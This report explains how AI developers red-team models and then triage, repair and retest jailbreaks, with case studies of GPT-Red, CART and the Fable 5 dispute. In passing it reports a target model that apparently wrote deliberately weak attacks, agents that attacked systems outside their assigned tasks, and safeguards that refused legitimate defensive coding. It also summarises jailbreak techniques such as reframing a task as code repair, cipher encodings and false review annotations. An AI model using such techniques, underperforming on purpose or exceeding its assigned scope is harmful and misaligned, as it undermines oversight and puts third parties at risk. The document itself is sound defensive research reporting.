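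CART chooses among categories by Thompson sampling. For a category with n tests and f failures, it draws a random number from a Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1) distribution, which describes how plausible each failure rate is given the results so far. It then picks the category with the highest draw. Suppose one category has failed in 8 of 20 tests and another in none of 3. CART would still pick the second about 14% of the time, because three tests are too few to rule out a high failure rate. If the second category had gone 20 tests without a failure, CART would pick it less than 0.1% of the time.

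This rule returns to weaknesses by design, so CART needs another way to prevent repetition. Each new test must differ from recent ones in features such as the subject, language, format or role that the prompt assigns, and the generator records what it changed. The generator receives short descriptions of only the 12 most recent tests and the five highest-risk ones, so an older pattern can reappear unnoticed.

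CART also records whether each finding came from a test that repeated a known case, one that adapted a known case, or one that the generator devised alone. If an adapted test makes the target fail when the original did not, the developer can compare the two to see which change might have mattered. In a short run of 41 tests, four came from known cases and the generator devised the other 37.

In one 99-test run, the initial scan of 12 tests found no failures, and the thirteenth test found the first. Of the 87 tests after the scan, 58 went to the two weakest categories. Across seven recent models and three collections of test cases, CART found a higher rate of failures than replaying stored prompts in every case where the researchers had a replay result to compare.

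When Kimi K2.6 was the target, replaying stored prompts produced failure rates between 0% and 5.5%, depending on the judge. With CART, the average failure rate across judges depended heavily on the generator, ranging from 13% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 58% with GPT-5.5. Because CART deliberately searches for failures, these rates don't estimate how often Kimi fails in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues didn't report confidence intervals or test CART without its diversity rule, so the results support adaptive testing in general more than they support that rule.

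### A target that can diagnose but not attack

After an attack fails, the tester has to work out what went wrong before proposing a better one. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) tested whether the target could do either job. Their targets were AI agents working in simulated business systems, and an attack counted as successful only if it caused the specified harmful change in the system.

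Attacks succeeded on 57.3% of tasks when separate sessions of the same model diagnosed the failures and proposed new attacks. The success rate was 63.2% when the target diagnosed its own failures and a separate session wrote the next attack, and 46.2% when the target did both.

The target's advantage in diagnosis seems to come from having the full record of what it did. An agent may fail to follow a planted instruction because it recognised the attack, or because an earlier tool call failed and it never reached the relevant step. These failures can look the same from outside but require different changes to the attack. When the researchers removed the target's reasoning from this record, the success rate of later attacks fell by 6 to 17 percentage points.

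Refusals explain much of the target's weakness at writing attacks. The target refused on 47.8% of tasks when it had to write the next attack, compared with 13.9% when a separate session wrote it. However, one version of GPT-5.1 refused on only 3.6% of tasks, and its success rate on direct attacks still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. The researchers say this drop is consistent with the model deliberately writing weak attacks, but they don't claim to know its motive.

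A developer could easily mistake the generator's refusal to attack, or a weak attempt, for evidence that the target is robust. The penalty for self-attack was smaller with GPT-5.5, at between 2 and 11 points. The number of tasks and the attack budget appear only in supplementary material, and the paper gives no error margins, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

### What OpenAI has published about GPT-Red

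GPT-Red combines reinforcement learning with repeated attempts. It specialises in prompt injection, which includes the agent hijacking that CAISI used against ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI trained it alongside a varied group of targets. It rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks, and the targets for resisting them and completing their original tasks, so a target couldn't do well by refusing to work.

Each exercise limited what GPT-Red could change, usually to one tool result or a few unimportant files. GPT-Red could try attacks on the target and revise them before submitting a final version. If the final version broke the rules, it received no reward. Wallace and colleagues name diversity as a goal, but the training steps they describe include no separate reward for novelty. They expect variety to come from the range of targets and exercises, and from the targets improving during training. This approach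 resembles Active Attacks, but without the reset.

OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in a copy of a public prompt injection contest, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training. Some of the gap probably comes from being able to query the target repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's specialised training, roughly matched the human testers when it wrote a single attack and did better when it could query the target.

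In another test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy, then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including cutting the price of an expensive item and cancelling another customer's order. This test is more realistic than a benchmark, but it is a single case.

OpenAI used GPT-Red to help train GPT-5.6 and says it used earlier versions on previous models. This practice began with GPT-5.3 according to the announcement, but with GPT-5.2 according to the paper. The company keeps GPT-Red internal because of its capabilities. That is sensible, but it means outsiders can't check these results or see how varied the attacks are.

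### When the judge is wrong

In all of these systems, the judge's errors affect later attempts as well as the final score. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attacks work, and the judge accepts all 10 but also wrongly accepts 2% of the other 990, or about 20. Two-thirds of the rewards then go to attacks that failed. If the judge tends to score alarming but useless fiction as dangerous advice, the generator will learn to elicit more of it. If the judge rejects attacks that work, the generator will learn to abandon them.

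This might explain part of Tava's result. Tava acknowledges that the judge's preferences could have contributed to the rise of hypothetical framing, and nobody checked a sample of the attacks by hand. OpenAI changed how it grades its direct prompt injection tests for GPT-5.6 to remove ambiguity and make the grader harder to exploit.

Zhang and colleagues had six models review 282 decisions by CART's judge, and the reviewers agreed with 98.9% of the pass-or-fail verdicts. However, the reviewers were all language models, which may miss the same errors. Small disagreements may also matter more in a loop, because the judge's verdicts determine which weaknesses the generator pursues. With GPT-5.5 as the generator and Kimi as the target, the measured failure rate was 28% when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge and 77% when Gemini was. Each pairing ran only once, so part of the difference may be chance.

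Where possible, the judge should check what happened, as Kang and colleagues did by inspecting the simulated systems after each attack. This is much harder when the harm lies in the content of an answer. In those cases, a developer can use a second judge that doesn't affect the rewards and have people check some of its decisions during the run, before the generator builds on a mistake.

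## How developers rank and repair a repeated failure

Once a tester or an automated system finds a convincing failure, the developer has to decide how much it matters and what to change. Security teams call this triage, and it largely determines whether the weakness gets a quick patch, months of work or no repair.

### From a report to a ranked failure

The developer first tries to reproduce the failure, which can take more attempts than the team expects. If an attack works one time in ten, there is a 59% chance that five attempts will all fail. The developer would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. The team also has to test the version the tester attacked, with the same safeguards switched on, because testers with privileged access often work on configurations that customers never see.

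The developer then compares the report with earlier ones. Filing reports by exact prompt makes every rewording look like a new, minor problem, so some developers may prefer to file them by suspected weakness. This makes the pattern easier to see, but if the diagnosis is wrong, the developer may close several reports that its repair did not address. A sensible compromise is to group reports by technique, note which groups might share a weakness, and retest the attack in every report in a group before closing any of them. The number of reports in a group is a poor guide to its importance, since one tester can file a dozen variants in a day. Their dates are more useful, because a new report after a supposed repair suggests that the repair was too narrow.

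After judging the severity, the developer has to work out which layer failed. Suppose a tester gets a dangerous answer from a product that has a classifier and a system for banning accounts. The classifier may never have received the text, may have scored it as harmless, or may have flagged the conversation without anything happening to the account. More classifier training would help only if the classifier had scored the text as harmless.

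The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 reports to OpenAI included failures of the first kind. OpenAI says the institute found configuration flaws that could let malicious content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed them by changing the product's configuration. It doesn't say how it ranked the institute's reports or how many of them led to product, enforcement or classifier repairs. The roughly weekly meetings probably helped with triage, because the testers could explain an ambiguous failure to the engineers who had to repair it.

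### Anthropic's severity framework

AI developers have no agreed scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposed four criteria for such a scale after a dispute with the US government over a single jailbreak. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says the scale is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

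A longer draft from Anthropic, which covers only cybersecurity, explains how to score each criterion. An invented finding illustrates how the scoring might apply. A tester gets a model to find one type of flaw in file-handling code. No public tool can find these flaws, and the output would save an expert several days. The technique takes many retries, and the tester has told only the developer.

| Criterion | What raises the score | The invented finding |
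|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have | High, because it speeds up experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | It works on more kinds of target or task | Low, because it works on one type of flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes less effort and less skill with language models | Low, because it needs many retries |
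| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily | Zero, because a trusted tester has kept it confidential |

The developer adds up the scores to get a provisional level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale: None (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The invented finding would probably come out as Low or Medium. The developer can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single very damaging output, the lack of a near-term repair, and a link with another open finding that makes the two much worse together. The last reason would have applied to the flaws in ChatGPT Agent that CAISI at first thought nobody could exploit.

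A finding's level can change while the model stays the same. If someone posted the invented technique online, its discoverability score would rise to the maximum. If a widely available model could find the same flaws, the capability gain would fall to zero, and under the draft's rules the scoring would stop at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have been severe, but the same output today gives an attacker no advantage because every scanner detects the flaw.

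This comparison makes sense for judging what one jailbreak adds, but it could make the industry look safer than it is. If three developers release models with similar hacking skills, each can point to the other two and rate its own jailbreaks as harmless, although together they have made attackers considerably more capable. The result also depends on which tools the developer counts as widely available. A developer benefits from counting more tools, so outsiders should be able to check the comparison.

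### Instance and class fixes after the 2025 government tests

In 2025, government testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for jailbreaks. Anthropic describes different kinds of repair for different findings.

The testers found that certain false annotations, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed the material, could get a conversation past the classifiers. Anthropic says it patched these vulnerabilities, but it doesn't say whether the patch covers only the annotations the testers used (an instance fix) or false claims of approval in general (a class fix).

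Testers also found a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that the usual detection methods missed them. Anthropic says that rather than just patching this exploit, it "fundamentally" restructured its safeguards to deal with the underlying class of vulnerability. It doesn't describe the new design. Further training might not have been enough, because more examples of an attack don't much help a classifier that never receives the information it needs to recognise that attack. Dinan and colleagues' classifier had this problem with remarks that were offensive only in context.

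Some repairs fall between these two. After the testers disguised requests with ciphers and character substitutions, Anthropic improved its detection and says that it now works regardless of the encoding method. Anthropic is therefore claiming to have fixed a whole class of attacks, and a broad one, since people can keep inventing new encodings. For attacks that split harmful text into innocent-looking pieces, it claims only "targeted improvements" to its filters.

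The universal jailbreak that testers refined with an automated system apparently came after the restructuring, and Anthropic was still using it to improve its safeguards when it published the account. A fix for one class of attack can work against that class and still leave the developer with universal jailbreaks to repair. Similarly, the UK institute judged that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger, but it could still find universal attacks near the end of its testing.

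### The Fable 5 jailbreak and the export controls

The most public dispute over a repair so far concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners and put much stronger safeguards on Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and internal teams spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before launch and found no universal jailbreak.

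Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a narrower way around Fable 5's refusals. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) describes a review of Amazon's report by Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security. The researchers gave the model code with known flaws. It refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they presented the task as ordinary repair work. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same approach to look for weaknesses. According to Anthropic, in one case the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

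*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. The government found out almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's competitors.

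The next day, the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Accounts of the negotiations conflict. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government set a 90-minute deadline after giving no earlier sign that it saw Fable as a national security threat. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, drawing on Politico's work, reports that senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade the company to take Fable down voluntarily. It quotes one official who called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

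That afternoon, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without government approval. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

### The dispute over severity

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. On 12 June it described the flaws that Fable 5 found as minor and previously known, and said that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. By 30 June it had tested this further and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models that it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

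Outside experts largely agreed. Moussouris wrote that finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix is the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security. In her view, Anthropic "cannot meaningfully" fix what Amazon found without weakening the model for defenders. She wasn't fully independent, because Anthropic had asked her to review the report, but about 100 security professionals made a similar case in an open letter and said they already used other models for the same work.

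The government had a different view of both the risk and Anthropic's conduct. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of refusing to fix the jailbreak because Amodei didn't consider it a serious risk. Sacks said the company had prioritized keeping a consumer product on sale over safety. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities for damaging the government's trust. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports the government's reasoning that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak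 the model, so could the country's adversaries.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic and its defenders asked how much this jailbreak helped an attacker, and the evidence that it helped very little seems strong. Officials also worried about what such an early jailbreak implied for the safeguards on an unusually dangerous model. That concern is reasonable because a narrow jailbreak can lead to a broader one. However, the reports of the government's position describe no test showing that Amazon's technique could give access to the more dangerous abilities of Mythos.

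Anthropic's test results would put the capability gain at zero, making the finding a CJS-0 under the severity framework. But Anthropic proposed the framework after the dispute, and the rule that ends the scoring at zero gain is essentially the argument it had made against the government. Its description of the finding also changed. The 12 June statement mentions finding and fixing flaws but not the exploit code, which appears in the 30 June account. Anthropic lists exploit development among the things Fable 5's classifiers should block, though it treats finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. So the exploit demonstration may have been a failure of the safeguards even if it added nothing to an attacker's abilities.

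The government may have had reasons besides the jailbreak for imposing the export controls. Albergotti's source said officials suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable's release, after Anthropic gave Mythos to more organisations than the government had approved.

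Some people who favoured regulation criticised the procedure. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that export limits on advanced models may sometimes be warranted, but need a transparent process and consistent standards. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair process set by statute, and that this order did not meet that standard.

### The new classifier and its cost to users

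Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington within two days, but the first talks ended without agreement. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report.

Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It says that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, so it is evidence of a good instance fix but does not show how well the classifier handles variants.

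When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. This makes the block less inconvenient, but it also makes the security benefit less clear. Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration, so someone who repeats Amazon's request may get a similar answer from the weaker model unless its own safeguards intervene. The repair makes more sense as a way to stop people from using this technique to reach abilities that only Fable 5 has.

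Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but the company gives no rate. Even a small increase could affect many people. Suppose, with invented figures, that users send 10 million coding requests a day and that 1,000 of them use the reported technique. A classifier that blocks 99% of those stops 990 attacks. If it also wrongly blocks another 0.2% of the remaining requests, about 20,000 harmless requests are blocked, or roughly 20 for each attack stopped.

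Anthropic had already accepted a high rate of wrongly blocked requests before Amazon's report. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With this margin, a jailbreak can get past the classifier and still reach only low-risk material. But security workers were complaining on launch day that Fable 5 refused basic defensive tasks.

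Moussouris was right that blocking the reported technique would hinder some defensive work, but too pessimistic if she meant that Anthropic could not block it. In a later post, she criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". Blocking the whole class of techniques would hinder defenders much more, because repairing code involves finding its flaws, and Anthropic could prevent that only by blocking a large part of ordinary programming.

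One alternative is to set permissions by user. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in October that security professionals who qualify could apply for one of three levels of access, with classifiers that block less. This should help the people whom the safeguards hinder most, but not a programmer who only wants to fix a bug and has no reason to apply as a security professional.

### What Anthropic promised after Fable 5

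When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give government partners expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to work with the testers. It also promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that others can test them independently. It said it would provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and work towards a voluntary testing standard for the industry.

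Anthropic is also setting up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and has opened a programme for researchers to submit new jailbreaks. For the most severe jailbreaks, it says it will start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

Some of these promises extend what Anthropic already did. For example, the government had tested Fable 5 before launch, and the dispute happened anyway. The promise to share new safeguards for independent testing may be more useful, because outsiders could check figures such as the 99%. Faster triage might also have helped in June, though Kahn notes that it was still unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. Without that date, nobody outside the companies can judge whether Anthropic was slow to respond.

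### Repair by repeated training

Developers can block a bad answer with a classifier, which leaves the model itself unchanged. They can also train the model on its failures, attack it again and repeat the process.

Ge, Zhou and colleagues at Meta automated this process in *MART* (2023). They started with about 2,400 hand-written attack prompts and used most of them to train an attacking model. In each round, the attacker wrote new prompts that resembled its earlier successes, and the target model answered them. One scoring model rated each answer for safety, and another rated it for helpfulness. The attacker then trained on the prompts that had drawn unsafe answers, while the target trained on its own answers that had scored well on both measures.

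The researchers used the helpfulness score to keep the target from learning to refuse everything. In one example, the target's refusal to write a tweet based on a stereotype scored 0.91 for safety but 0.27 for helpfulness, so they left it out of the training. They kept an answer that explained legal ways to save money on taxes, which scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness.

After four rounds, the best of several results was an 84.7% drop in the rate of unsafe answers to attack prompts, compared with a model that had received little safety training. This is a relative reduction, so a model that started with 30% unsafe answers would end with about 4.6%. Ge and colleagues report that helpfulness on ordinary prompts stayed stable. The weak baseline left plenty of room for improvement, so a developer whose model already refuses most attacks shouldn't expect a similar gain.

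The target's training method also limited the repair. In the middle rounds, the target usually gave one answer to each prompt, so if that answer was unsafe, it had no safe answer to the same prompt to train on. It therefore learned mostly from attacks it had resisted, and Ge and colleagues relied on this learning to carry over to similar attacks that had succeeded. By the last round, the target had little new to learn from, so they sampled several answers to each prompt to find more usable examples.

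Microsoft used a similar "break-fix" cycle for its Phi-3 models in 2024. Its red team attacked a model, the developers prepared training data aimed at the failures and retrained the model, and the red team attacked again. Human testers could notice new kinds of harm that an attacking model trained on earlier successes might never elicit, but each round took more work than with MART.

Active Attacks (2025) and OpenAI's GPT-Red (2026) are successors to these methods. In GPT-Red, the reward that targets get for completing their original tasks serves the same purpose as MART's helpfulness score. In all of these methods, the repair is only as broad as the attacks used in training, so the loss of variety that Tava measured matters to developers as well as testers.

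### When an instance fix is the right choice

An instance fix makes sense when attackers are already using a technique or could start at any moment, because users would stay exposed while engineers designed a general defence. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in one day, for example, whereas designing a general defence against agent hijacking would have taken far longer.

A patch can also be enough for a minor failure. If a jailbreak produces only information that any search engine would give, a developer may even reasonably leave it alone and spend the time on something more serious. But developers have to judge severity across the whole group of reports, because five findings that look trivial separately may come from one serious weakness.

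Developers may also reject a class fix because it would burden users too much, as probably happened with Fable 5. But the burden from narrow repairs can add up too. If ten patches each wrongly block a different 0.1% of requests, they block 1% in total, and a redesign that wrongly blocks 0.5% would be better for users.

An instance fix achieves little if a tester can easily get around it, for example by taking a minute to switch from a blocked cipher to another. The developer can estimate how easy this is by asking the original tester to spend another hour on the repaired system. If the tester succeeds within that hour, the developer should keep the patch as a temporary measure and leave the report open, with a named engineer and a date for a broader repair.

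## How a repair is retested, and what a pass shows

Developers can check a repair by giving the original tester another hour, or they can use quicker checks that catch less. A developer who says a repair "passed retesting" could mean any of these, and they justify very different amounts of confidence.

### Four checks on a repair

The weakest check is to replay the reported attack word for word. If the swimming conversation still ends with the chatbot agreeing about the cramps, the repair has failed and the developer can stop testing. If the chatbot no longer agrees, the repair may still be only an instance fix. Replaying is worth doing first because it takes minutes and catches repairs that never reached the product.

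The next check uses reworded variants. For the swimming failure, these might change the false claim, the user's tone, the language or the number of repetitions. The engineer who made the repair should not see the variants in advance. Variants show how well the repair works beyond the original case, but only for the kinds of changes their writer thought of.

A stronger check is to have testers try new attacks on the repaired system, changing their technique whenever one fails. An attack designed or adjusted for a particular defence is called an adaptive attack. Withstanding adaptive attacks is the best evidence that a repair works, because a determined attacker would also adapt. But this testing is slow, and when testers find nothing, the repair may be good or they may just have run out of ideas.

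The developer also has to check that benign requests still work, because a chatbot that refuses everything would pass the other three checks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Luna, the smallest GPT-6 model, refused 87.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 79.8% for the more capable GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

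The benign requests should come from the same subject area as the repair. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it ought to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. But it also blocked 4.7% of the benign ones, up from 1%. In OpenAI's own biology test, wrongful refusals rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. Yet OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests in general. Both can be true, so a developer who looked only at the general result would miss the increase in wrongful refusals in biology. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 likewise had a downside for routine coding.

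### What 100 clean replays can rule out

Suppose a developer replays an attack 100 times after a repair and it never works. The attack's true success rate may still be above zero. If each try works with probability p, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 3%. Statisticians call 3% the 95% upper bound, because any higher rate would produce 100 straight failures less than 5% of the time. After n replays with no successes, the bound is about 3/n, so getting it below 1% takes about 300 replays, and getting it below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

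Even a 3% success rate matters because attackers can try again. Twenty independent tries at that rate succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. The true rate after the repair could well be zero, but 100 replays aren't enough to rule out a rate of 3%, at which nearly half of the people who try twenty times would succeed.

An attack that rarely worked before the repair also needs more replays afterward than one that usually worked, just as it takes more tries to reproduce.

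Now suppose the developer also writes 40 variants, tries each of them once, and finds that eight work.

| Check | Successes | Observed rate | Plausible range for the true rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 3% | At most about 46% |
| Variants | 8 of 40 | 20% | About 10% to 35% | About 99% at the observed rate |

If the developer reported only the replays, it could truthfully say that the attack's success rate was probably below 3%, but anyone who reworded the attack would succeed far more often. Pooling the replays and the reworded attempts would also be misleading. The combined rate is 8 in 140, or 5.7%, but the developer could bring it below 1% just by running 1,000 replays instead of 100.

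These calculations assume that the tries are independent, which they often aren't. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so 100 identical replays may test it only once. The replays are more informative about the model because its answers vary from run to run.

If eight of 40 attack variants succeed when each is tried once, it could be that every variant works one time in five, or that eight always work and the other 32 never do. Someone who picks one variant at random and tries it twenty times would succeed about 99% of the time in the first case but only 20% of the time in the second. The developer can find out which is closer to the truth by running each variant several times.

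Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their later tries are more likely to succeed. But each flagged attempt may bring them closer to losing their account. The simple calculation leaves out both effects, so its result can be too high or too low.

Some developers now publish results for repeated attempts. Gray Swan, a company that builds red-teaming tools, tried 1,810 prompt injections on Astra and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

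### Turning a finding into a regression test

To turn the swimming report into a regression test, the developer stores the conversation along with the model version, the settings, the active safeguards and a rule for deciding whether the chatbot gave in. The developer should then run the test on the unrepaired model, which ought to fail. If that model passes, the test can't detect the fault, and a pass by any later version won't show that the fault is fixed.

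Because a chatbot's answers vary, the test needs a set number of runs and a limit on failures, such as no more than two in 100. With 500 stored tests and a 1% false-alarm rate on each, a developer should still expect about five false alarms per release from chance alone. Engineers who get used to false alarms may dismiss a real failure, so it makes sense to rerun any failed test with many more tries.

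Long conversations are harder to reuse as tests because the transcript contains the old model's replies. If the developer keeps those replies, the new model writes only the last answer in a conversation it might have handled differently from the start. If the developer keeps only the user's messages, those messages may no longer make sense. For example, the user might angrily repeat the claim about cramps to a chatbot that has just asked where the claim came from.

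One solution is to have another model play the user, with instructions to pursue the same aim and respond to whatever the chatbot says. OpenAI does this in its mental health tests and grades every reply in the conversation. This makes the test more realistic, but the conversation differs on each run, so the developer has to compare versions of the chatbot over many conversations.

A regression test can also recreate the circumstances of a failure without replaying it. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking challenges, broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then took the hardest ExploitGym challenges and planted a second copy of each answer in the surrounding infrastructure, where a model could reach it only by attacking something outside its assignment. Without its production safeguards and at its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol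 mounted a substantial attack on these decoys 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) designed a different test in response to incidents of this kind. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that models attempted in a simulated environment with their cyber classifiers switched off. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge more often than the earlier models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. How often it did so depended heavily on the wording of the task. OpenAI reports that Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

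Astra looks safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in one test and more dangerous in the other, although both check whether a model attacks things it was never asked to attack. If OpenAI had used only the decoys, it would have recorded a perfect score for Astra.

### Defences that passed fixed tests

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a fixed test can miss. The researchers, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, studied 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. But such defences are typically tested with a fixed collection of old attacks, or with a general-purpose attack program not adjusted to the defence.

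Nasr and colleagues chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, adapted it to that defence and gave it plenty of computing power. Some attacks used the model's internal calculations, some trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and some repeatedly altered the most promising prompts. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 people. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely fooled the scoring system.

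Most of the defences now failed more than 90% of the time. Two of them, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, are meant to keep a model on the user's task while it reads untrusted material. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adapted search succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. Contestants also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

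A third defence, RPO, adds to the prompt an instruction that its designers optimised against earlier jailbreaks. Adapted attacks succeeded against it 96% to 98% of the time. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these three defences and those that worked without them. The defences were in effect elaborate instance fixes that blocked a list of known prompts.

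The researchers tested whether each defence could be broken on its own, and deliberately did not measure how hard it was to break. A product that combines several defences with monitoring and account bans might hold up much better, at least against attackers with less time and money. Even so, a rise in the attack success rate from near zero to above 90% shows that the original test was a very poor guide to what an adaptive attacker could do.

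### Retests of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra

Cuarto Poder's *GPT-5.5, un nuevo modelo de OpenAI* reports that experts at the UK institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI updated its safeguards in response, but the institute could not confirm that the changes worked. They may have worked, but nobody outside OpenAI could verify this without the final configuration and enough time to attack it.

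For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published figures from before and after a repair. It measured how many tasks from CyberGym, a set of hacking problems, an attacker could complete using the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found. With the blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attacker's success rate was 10.0% at first and 0% after further repairs.

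The fall from 10% to 0% comes from replaying one attack. When the UK institute searched for new attacks on GPT-5.6, it found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. These jailbreaks also seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

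The institute's testers again had privileged access, so ordinary attackers would probably need longer. The repairs may also have made each new jailbreak harder to find, which a count of successful rounds doesn't measure. But a reader who saw only the first result would think OpenAI had solved the problem, when its most capable outside testers were still finding jailbreaks.

OpenAI ran these checks on Astra in roughly the order described above. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company used regression tests to make sure that Astra's safeguards still covered all the jailbreaks from earlier testing, and added a new wave of attacks from its latest automated red-teamers. Neither the old cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations on established attacks produced any successful exploits on ExploitBench, another hacking benchmark. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found more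 jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI says it has put repairs in place and is still testing them.

Four private companies also attacked Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak counted only if it unlocked prohibited help while preserving the model's ability to do the work, so the companies might have found lesser jailbreaks that didn't qualify.

OpenAI's best-known figure for Astra comes from a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts, of which Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0%. For high-risk biology, refusals rose from 5.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 97.3% with Astra. As with GPT-5.6, these tests covered only the models, not the production safeguards.

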